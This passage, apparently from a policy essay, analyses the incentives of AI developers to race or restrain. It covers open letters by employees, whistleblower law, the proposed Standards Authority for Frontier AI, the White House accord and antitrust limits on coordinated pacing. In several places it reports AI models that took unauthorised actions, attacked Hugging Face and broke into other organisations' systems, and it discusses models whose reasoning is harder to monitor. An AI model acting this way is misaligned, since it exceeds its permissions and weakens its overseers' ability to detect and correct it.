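After the incident, the gap between the most and least worried firms grows from 45 to 57 points. Restraint becomes easier for the two firms that were already concerned, but the least worried firm still prefers to race. The incident would have to be at least 3.8 times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe to get that firm out of deadlock.

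In Tan's model, an incident can even speed up the race by convincing a firm that its rival is careless. After OpenAI's failure, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had had similar, less severe incidents. Someone in the Saviour's Trap would be expected to treat the failure as evidence that OpenAI was careless.

Shared testing is better suited to that kind of disagreement. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, each could compare the faults in the other's models with those in its own. A firm that has made this comparison has less excuse for assuming that it is the safer one. Tests of existing models provide much less information about systems that nobody has built. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* predicts that beliefs will converge as the risks become more apparent, but that a survey of American and Chinese experts today would produce contradictory answers and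 no clear majority.

An earlier experiment suggests that quick agreement is unlikely. Forecasters who were worried about AI and forecasters who were not worked together to find questions, answerable by 2030, whose answers would most change their minds. Neither group moved much towards the other's view. Their estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 were about 20 percentage points apart, and they expected the answer to one of their best questions to narrow the gap by about one point.

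## Researchers acting across company lines

Researchers who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on what their employers should do. Staff of competing firms have signed joint letters, resigned publicly and worked on common standards. If researchers could hold every firm to the same norm, a firm that invested in safety would have less reason to fear losing ground to rivals that didn't.

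### When experts shape policy

Haas (1992), in *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, describes how networks of experts, which Haas calls epistemic communities, influence governments. Members of an epistemic community have recognised expertise and share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. One example is the group with expertise in atmospheric science that worked to protect the ozone layer.

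Leaders turn to these experts when they do not understand a problem well enough to know what they want, often only after a crisis. By explaining what causes what, the experts can change how leaders see their own interests. The experts' influence lasts longer if they gain posts in the bodies that run the policy. When experts split into rival camps, leaders tend to decide on political grounds.

Haas was writing about states, but executives can be just as unsure. If experts convince a firm that racing is much more dangerous than it had thought, the firm may move from a deadlock to an assurance game without anyone paying or punishing it.

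### How well AI safety researchers fit

AI safety researchers share some beliefs about cause and effect. In July 2026, employees of the leading developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reproduces in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories agreed that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control the results, and that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone.

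The signatories did not say how likely a disaster is, and researchers' estimates vary enormously. Researchers also lack a common standard of evidence, whereas atmospheric scientists could measure the ozone. One signatory from Google DeepMind pointed out that developers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters.

A community may not need to agree on everything. Adler (1992) studied the American experts whose ideas led to the treaty limiting missile defences, and suggests that they were several factions that shared some views and opposed the same rivals.

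The American government was uncertain about AI in mid-2026. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), it had spent two months restricting some new models and releasing others, with few published rules. The attack on Hugging Face was then the kind of shock that Haas describes, and the letter appeared about a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

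Researchers also have access to decision-makers. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, told a Senate hearing that he had resigned because he "lost faith" that the company would make responsible decisions about AGI on its own (Saunders, 2024). Signatories of the July letter inside the firms included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

Such close access makes it harder to tell experts from their employers. In Haas's account, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from a debate if new evidence undermined their beliefs about cause and effect, whereas an interest group would continue. Employees who own shares in an AI company have an interest in the outcome. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Altman has also said that OpenAI helped shape the letter's wording, according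 to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### Refusing work and leaving

The most direct thing researchers can do is withhold their labour, but that is a collective action problem too. Suppose a project needs 40 of a firm's 50 specialists, so it stops only if at least eleven refuse to work on it. A specialist who expects few others to refuse would be risking a job without stopping the project. In LaCroix and Mohseni's game among AI researchers, too, a sacrifice is effective only if enough people make it.

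AI weakens researchers' threat to stop a project by refusing to work on it. According to Nolan, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude models were already writing most of the code it added to its own software. Suppose a project needs 40 of the 50 available specialists, so 11 refusals would stop it. If AI agents could do the work of 20 specialists, it would take 31 refusals. The few people who choose which experiments to run may be harder to replace, so their refusal might still matter.

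Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and urged other AI researchers to "call for different conditions" instead of keeping their heads down. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two senior Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly backed parts of Coxon's warning without resigning. Marks said that companies keep building partly because they fear less responsible competitors. A researcher who shares that fear will be reluctant to quit, because quitting could help those competitors.

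Resignations may also make a firm less careful, even if they embarrass it, because they can remove the people who argue for caution. If 20 of a firm's 100 researchers would argue for delaying a risky release and 10 of them quit, only 10 of the remaining 90 would argue for the delay. Some researchers who leave also start competitors, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI.

### Warning the public

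In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories argued that companies had only weak duties to tell governments about the risks of their systems and none to tell the public, so employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account.

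The letter asked AI companies to make four promises:

- not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away shares that an employee has already earned
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation
- to let staff raise concerns openly, provided that they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

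OpenAI had begun to give way on the first demand before the letter came out. When Daniel Kokotajlo left the company in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, although this put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. According to TechRepublic, on 18 May, 17 days before the letter, Altman said he was "embarrassed" that the company could have taken back employees' shares and promised to change the agreement.

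Few employees can risk so much. Foreign researchers may also lose the right to stay in the country if their visas depend on their jobs. A stock-market listing could help some staff speak out, because those who can sell their shares no longer depend on the company's goodwill. It could also keep others quiet until they can sell.

Confidentiality agreements are another obstacle. Senator Grassley's office argues that the restrictive agreements AI companies allegedly use discourage employees even from going to Congress.

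### What the law protects

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that their employer has broken the law, but many of the dangers that worry AI researchers are not illegal. The table compares the main American measures as they stood in August 2026. It is based on the account by Sayidali and colleagues and, for the employees SB 53 covers, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025).

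| Measure | Whom it protects | What they can report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Whistleblower Protection Act | Government employees | "Substantial and specific" dangers, among other things | In force |
| California's SB 53 | AI employees who assess risks, manage safety or respond to incidents | Violations, and risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage | In force since January 2026 |
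| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | AI employees | Violations, and "substantial and specific" dangers to the public or national security | Proposed in Congress |
| Amendment to the annual defence bill | AI employees and contractors | Nearly the same | Proposed in Congress |

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 covers fewer people than its supporters wanted because late amendments narrowed the group of eligible employees. The law also sets a high threshold for the dangers it covers. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody and did little economic damage, so an employee who had predicted it might not have met the threshold without arguing that something much worse could follow. Under the proposed federal laws, a reasonable belief in a substantial and specific danger would be enough.

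New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier developers' safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws could help whistleblowers indirectly, because an employee who reports a careless practice may be able to rely on ordinary whistleblower protections if the practice is illegal.

Even under a strong law, employees would still have to prove why they lost their jobs. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Other staff cannot tell who is right, and that uncertainty may be enough to keep them quiet.

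### Letters to employers and to the government

In February 2026, Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking their employers to support Anthropic, a competitor that had refused to let the American military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. More than 200 employees signed at first, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), and the total later approached a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

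Although the letter concerned military use rather than safety testing, the firms faced a similar collective action problem. Anthropic alone had refused the Pentagon's terms, and the Pentagon had responded by labelling it a "supply chain risk". If Google and OpenAI had also refused, Anthropic would have had less to lose. At the time of TechRadar's report, however, both were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

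"Pacing the Frontier" drew more signatures and asked less of employers. It asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down at the time. The non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI supported the initiative, according to Allwork.Space (2026).

The letter had 1,224 signatures a day after it appeared. Deseret News (2026) later counted 1,376, at least a quarter of them anonymous. Fudenberg and Koh call the signatories computer scientists, but the letter identifies them only as employees of frontier AI companies. The table shows an early count by Andrew Trask, which Mowshowitz reproduces, with staff numbers from LinkedIn.

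| Employer | Signatories | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares understate support among researchers, because the staff numbers include people in other jobs. Mowshowitz notes that a much larger share of the best-known researchers signed. Meta also had a substantial number of signatories, while SpaceX, which owns xAI, was notably absent. A norm that researchers enforce from inside will be weakest at a firm where few of them will sign.

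Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, criticized the letter for softening its message. In his view, a phrase such as "emerging risks" lets signatories mean human extinction while readers think of hacking. Mowshowitz accepts that the wording is deliberately vague but defends it because it allowed people with different views of the danger to sign.

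The letter was a good way to show that concern was widespread, but it was a poor commitment. OpenAI and Anthropic could both easily endorse it, and did, because it did not require them to do anything. A 2025 letter that demanded more came mostly from people outside the companies. According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, called for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely and strong public support for building it.

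### Recruits who explain their choice

Researchers can also put pressure on firms by choosing where to work. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes this as part of a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market forces push the others to copy it.

Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He says that once a few candidates have done this, the other companies become much more interested in X "almost without fail".

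If this works, it changes the payoffs. In the trust-threshold example, the starting values were R = 10, T = 8, S = 0 and P = 5. Suppose a firm that is careful alone attracts researchers worth 1 from its rival. S then rises to 1 and T falls to 7, which lowers the threshold from 0.71 to 0.57. In the prisoner's dilemma with T = 12, even a firm that fully trusted its rival would do better by restraining only if the researchers who moved were worth more than 2.

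The evidence for the mechanism is thin. Amodei runs the company that benefits from the story, and he doesn't name a practice or a rival that adopted one. A company that becomes interested in a practice also may not adopt it. Recruiters at other firms could confirm the account, as could records showing that practices spread soon after candidates mentioned them.

The signatures on the July letter are weak evidence that worried researchers preferred to work at Anthropic. Anthropic's staff signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's chief executive had signed too, which may have encouraged his employees. The figures also don't show whether losing recruits changed what other companies did.

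Candidates may not be telling the truth about their reasons. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that some may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how much the practice matters to recruits. Candidates can also only praise practices they have heard about, so a firm could respond by improving its visible practices while cutting testing that outsiders can't see.

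The mechanism also has a drawback. Talented people who choose the most careful firm help it move faster, which puts more pressure on its rivals. Amodei admits that the Race to the Top works best for a company in the lead and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

### A common standard for readable reasoning

Researchers could give firms a shared standard instead of leaving each to set its own. One attempt concerned the reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act, which people and monitoring software can check for signs that a model is planning something it should not. If models with less readable reasoning were cheaper or more capable, each firm would have a reason to give up this check before its rivals did.

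Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-authored a 2025 paper on monitoring AI models' reasoning and later said he wanted "to prevent a race into unmonitorability". Two days after that remark, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its own documents describe as harder to monitor. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) reports these details.

Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, says he worked with the company's executives and board to arrange a commitment among several companies to keep AI reasoning understandable. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired Balesni and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company said that the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers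 in dispute over AI risks*).

The researchers disagree with OpenAI. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He regarded talking to METR as his job. OpenAI has not published the details that would settle the dispute. Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, is not a neutral judge of it.

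Whoever is right, the case shows that researchers who negotiate a standard with other companies are vulnerable, because they have to discuss how their own systems work and their employer can later call that a leak. Before the talks start, agreeing on written rules about what they may share would protect both researchers and employers. Without such rules, other researchers may decide that this work is too risky.

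### Whether researchers have changed a firm's decisions

OpenAI's promise in 2024 to change its exit agreement is the clearest success. One researcher's costly refusal to sign, and the publicity around it, achieved more than a petition had. But the promise was about the company's treatment of its critics and did not commit it to building AI more carefully.

The training pauses in the summer of 2026 could be a more important case. In the September article, Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, partly in response to the staff's concerns, took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions. But the incidents alone gave both firms good reason to pause. OpenAI also began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August, so any effect on its pace was brief.

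Researchers have had more influence on the law and the public argument. Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law* describes SB 53 as a response to calls from industry insiders, among others. The July letter also helped make pacing a respectable position inside the industry, weeks before Amodei proposed a plan for it. It is less clear that researchers persuaded the executives. Amodei signed the letter himself, OpenAI helped write it, and Haas warns that leaders sometimes turn to experts to justify what they already want to do. A firm delaying a profitable model because its staff refused to release it would be better evidence of influence.

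## The leading firms' attempt to agree on pace and standards

The employees' letter of July 2026 did not ask any company to slow down. In September Amodei set out what the companies themselves should do. The next three months were the closest thing so far to a real-world test of the collective action models, because several close rivals said they wanted more caution and then had to decide what to commit to.

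### Amodei's three steps

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei proposed that companies pace development rather than pause it, with outsiders confirming that they took enough time to make their models safe. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can now learn a lot from studying existing models.

| Step | What it involves | Who has to act |
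|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | An outside team, such as METR, gets ongoing, employee-like access. It checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and helps assess training as well as finished models | Each company, alone if necessary |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress" | Rival companies, with government support for some measures |
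| Global coordination | Democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments and ways to verify them | Governments, including China's |

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, letting inspectors in, and called on governments to require the same of its rivals. It did not promise to slow down alone. A firm in an assurance game would behave this way, because inspections would barely slow it down, while a firm that slows down alone could lose its place.

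If Anthropic lets in outside evaluators who are free to publish what they find, rivals such as OpenAI can learn whether Anthropic is careful. This can raise their trust in Anthropic, but Anthropic learns nothing about them. It has more reason to trust them only if they respond by letting in evaluators too or by becoming more careful.

Altman and Musk quickly welcomed the essay. Two days after it appeared, however, Trump dismissed fears about AI's threat to humanity as "a hoax", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

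### The planned standards body

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the firms began their discussions before the essay. On 15 September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, confirmed that the discussions had been under way for several weeks.

The idea had been public since 14 July, when Hassabis proposed an American-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. FINRA is a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms and is overseen by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them.

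Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first also wanted the government involved, and the White House drafted an executive order. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) relays a report that the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it did anything more.

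By late September the firms planned to go ahead without government oversight. They tentatively called the new body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

The body would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting incidents and decide who is qualified to audit a developer. It would also turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices. That could be its most useful job, because many of those promises are too vague for a rival to check.

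The planners had not decided whether the body would test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some members of the working group doubt that it has the resources to keep up. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the body's enforcement powers were also unsettled.

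Without such powers, the body would have rules like FINRA's but lack what makes brokers obey them. It would resemble Responsible Care more than the nuclear operators' institute, which had the backing of an insurer and a government regulator. If insurers or large customers required AI firms to hold the body's certificate, that might substitute for the missing powers.

It was also unclear how independent the body would be. According to 李, the possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Some of the possible advisers had not been formally approached. If Barnes took the job, the head of a leading evaluator would be advising the body that decides which evaluators are qualified.

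### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Three of the companies had recently disclosed that their models had accessed systems they were not supposed to. Anthropic alone had reported four such cases (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

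Under the accord, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits, according to the text reproduced in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

| Layer | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor "the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment" in areas such as cyber, biological and chemical threats, and make sure that models do not hack or enter other systems "in unintended ways" |
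| Internal checks | Give a team the power to make sure that the controls "are operating as intended" and that the company fixes any problems |
| Outside checks | Have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess whether the controls work as intended |
| Board oversight | Have an "independent committee of the board of directors" receive reports from all these teams and make sure that the company fixes what they find |

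The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but for now it creates no legal duties. It leaves open the possibility that its measures will later become law.

The first layer covers training as well as release, so it reaches experimental models that rivals and customers never see, such as those that attacked Hugging Face. The fourth layer has the safety team report directly to a board committee, which makes it harder for company leaders to keep safety warnings from the board. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed such warnings from inside the company months before its models first broke into other organisations' systems.

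The third layer is weaker than it looks because the auditor judges whether the controls work as the company intended, so a company that set modest goals for them can pass easily. The outside audits under Responsible Care had the same weakness.

Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. This overstates the similarity, since an auditor who visits once a year would satisfy the accord's third layer. The four layers also put no limit on how fast a company may improve its models.

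### Who is bound, and what a breach would cost

In his second essay, in November, Amodei proposed a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI from reaching full recursive self-improvement, and would control the pace of frontier development more broadly. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hoped to formalise them.

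| Commitment | Who is bound | To what | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise of September | Anthropic | Employee-like access for outside evaluators | The evaluators | Bad publicity |
| Standards body, as planned in September | Nobody yet | Testing, incident reports and specific safety practices | Qualified auditors, and perhaps the body itself | Undecided |
| White House accord | Six companies | Four layers of controls, and regular meetings | An outside auditor and the company's own board | Bad publicity |
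| Amodei's proposed law | Nobody unless Congress passes it | The five elements above | Auditors and embedded evaluators | Whatever penalty Congress sets |

A company that breaks one of the voluntary commitments faces no fine for that alone. It could give the accord some legal force by writing the four layers into the safety framework that California's SB 53 makes enforceable, but it could later remove them.

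A federal law could change T, the payoff from racing alone, for every American developer at once. It would work even on firms that prefer mutual racing. Lehane said OpenAI would support "whatever we can get through", but according to Claims Journal, the odds of Congress passing any AI proposal before the end of the year were slim.

### Where antitrust law draws the line

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. Courts judge most agreements by the rule of reason, which means they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. They usually condemn "naked" restraints, such as deals to fix prices or limit output, without doing this weighing.

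Applied to AI, these principles suggest roughly the following.

| What the firms might agree to do | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| Warn each other about attacks or dangerous behaviour in models | Ordinary safety cooperation, if they leave out prices and product plans |
| Use the same safety tests and the same standards for auditors | Usually lawful, if other developers can meet the standards on fair terms |
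| Withhold any model that fails an agreed test | Uncertain, and more so if the test demands more than safety requires |
| Train no faster than an agreed rate, or release models on agreed dates | Possibly unlawful whatever the motive, because it limits output |

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is the Supreme Court case that should worry the firms most. The engineers' society had banned competitive bidding, arguing that engineers who competed on price would cut corners and endanger the public. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was the problem. AI developers would make almost the same argument as the society to justify limiting the pace of development, since they think competition makes them careless.

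OpenAI and Anthropic seem to disagree about how much antitrust law matters here. Lehane said the three companies did not need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety, and compared their talks to safety cooperation among airlines. Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Both can be right, because Lehane was talking about safety in general and Amodei about measures that would affect the pace of development. The first two rows of the table fit Lehane's claim, and the last row fits Amodei's.

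*AI & Antitrust* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, America's largest business lobby, quotes seven unnamed experts on whether a coordinated slowdown should get special treatment under antitrust law. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. For example, the firms could describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge it.

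One expert pointed to a long history of industries that set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited the *Professional Engineers* case and warned that an agency that excused lost competition for the sake of safety might soon have to excuse it for other social goals. Seven experts are too few to represent the profession, but their opinions suggest that the firms would struggle to get an exemption even from lawyers who take their worries seriously.

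AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, and the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A much narrower bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to take their data. It would protect the warnings in the first row of the table, but not an agreement to limit the pace of development.

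On 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). A business review letter would not prevent such a suit, because it states only whether the Justice Department itself intends to challenge the conduct. Private plaintiffs who win antitrust cases can collect three times their losses.

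A small legal risk can badly damage cooperation. In the trust-threshold example, R was 10, T was 8, S was 0 and P was 5. If mutual restraint exposes each firm to an expected legal cost of 1, R falls to 9 and the trust threshold rises from 0.71 to 0.83. If the expected cost is more than 2, R falls below T and the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

Antitrust law also makes it awkward for firms to prove that they are slowing down. A firm could earn its rivals' trust by showing them its training schedule, but competitors who exchange schedules and then slow down look like a cartel. Evaluators embedded in each firm could help by telling its rivals only whether it had met the agreed safety standard, which would reassure them without revealing its plans. If Congress limited the pace of development by law, most of the difficulty would disappear, because the firms would be complying with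 a statute rather than an agreement among themselves.

### The case against letting the leaders set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei believes what he writes but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. In Karpf's view, Anthropic is winning the race, all three of Amodei's proposals would benefit it, and it could revise them whenever they got in its way. Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing.

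Amodei does ask for more than self-regulation. In the September essay he called on governments to require embedded evaluators, and in the November one he proposed a law. But a law requiring what Anthropic already does would burden its rivals more than Anthropic, so these proposals don't rule out Karpf's suspicion. Anthropic's support for a rule that burdened Anthropic most would be better evidence against it.

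Whether a limit on AI development would hurt the leading firm depends on the limit's form. If one firm is two months ahead and a rule halves everyone's speed, the follower needs four months to reach the leader's present position, so the leader's position becomes more secure. A limit on capability shrinks the lead, because the leader reaches the limit first and has to wait while the others catch up, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage", which followers could read as a plan to keep them behind.

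Anthropic's listing is weaker evidence against Amodei, because the company can spend the money it raised on safety as well as on speed, though its new shareholders will expect growth. OpenAI delayed its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions," in Altman's words. But it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, so the delay did not mean going without money.

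Karpf's most specific objection is to the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the government requires it. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earn a fifth of that will eventually want to work for the company they are judging, and evaluators who earn as much will probably depend on the same funders. Karpf also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

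The evaluators' financial ties to the developers are the easier problem to fix. All the developers could pay into a common fund that assigns the evaluators, and the evaluators could agree not to take a job at a company for some years after inspecting it. Giving evaluators authority is harder, since even the nuclear industry's inspectors needed a government order to settle the Peach Bottom case. Without a regulator's backing, evaluators can still say publicly that a company shut them out, which helps rivals decide whether to trust it.

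Some people in the industry also fear that Meta and the many developers of open models would have to meet standards they had no part in writing. The standards body's planners did not expect to evaluate these developers in the first round, but the body would decide which models count as frontier models and could bring them in later. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

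This objection is strongest against an exemption for a slowdown, which would let the leaders limit output together. It is weakest against shared tests, because a newcomer could use a published test for free. The danger with tests is their cost and who writes them, so the body could answer much of the criticism by giving smaller developers a vote and charging them less.

### What had changed by December

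Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, the step it could take alone. He was describing his own company, so a better test will be whether the evaluators publish something Anthropic would have preferred to keep quiet.

The standards body was still only a plan when its details became public in late September, with no chief executive, settled membership or penalties. The companies had considered Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI until June, to lead it. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told reporters that companies and politicians sometimes set up a new body mainly to answer public concern.

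There is little sign that development slowed. On 23 September Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down. Six days later, the company launched many products at its annual developer conference, including a personal assistant that can act more independently. OpenAI could release products while training its next model more slowly, so the launches don't prove that it broke its word. But it had already begun training a more powerful model in August, and that autumn The Information reported that Google was close to releasing Gemini 4, its new flagship.

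Epoch AI's index also rose faster after June, but that period includes the summer, so it can't show what happened after the essay. There was also no agreed normal speed for measuring a slowdown, so a company could say it was pacing itself and no rival could show otherwise.

Amodei's third step depended on governments. On 22 September, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI, and the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not restrain any company.

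### Assurance and cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send and doesn't bind the sender. Such messages can fail to produce restraint even when both firms prefer mutual restraint. With the starting payoffs above, a firm that plans to race gets 8 if its rival shows restraint and 5 if its rival races. It gains 3 by persuading its rival to show restraint, so it has as much reason to praise pacing as an honest firm does. Altman's and Musk's support for the essay therefore should not have raised anyone's trust by much.

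The accord has the same weakness. A signature does not help anyone tell careful firms from careless ones if both are equally willing to sign. Zuckerberg and Huang signed the accord, although they had opposed the government body that might have enforced such standards.

Admitting embedded evaluators is better evidence that a firm is careful than signing the accord, because a firm with something to hide has more to lose by letting them in. Suppose that 60 percent of careful firms and 15 percent of careless ones would admit evaluators. A rival that began with even odds should then be 80 percent confident that a firm with evaluators is careful, which is above the threshold of 71 percent. If all firms would sign the accord, seeing a signature should leave the rival at 50 percent.

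Talk is more useful for settling details once firms have some trust in one another. Two firms willing to use a common test still have to choose which one, and neither gains much by misleading the other about it. The regular meetings under the accord and the working group for the standards body could be good places to settle such details.

Some signatories may prefer that everyone race, which would put them in a deadlock rather than an assurance game. Nvidia would probably lose chip sales if the developers slowed down together. Meta was behind the leaders in June, and a limit on speed could keep it there. If these companies do prefer a race, neither evaluators nor meetings will change their minds. A law could change their payoffs, but the signatories left that for later.
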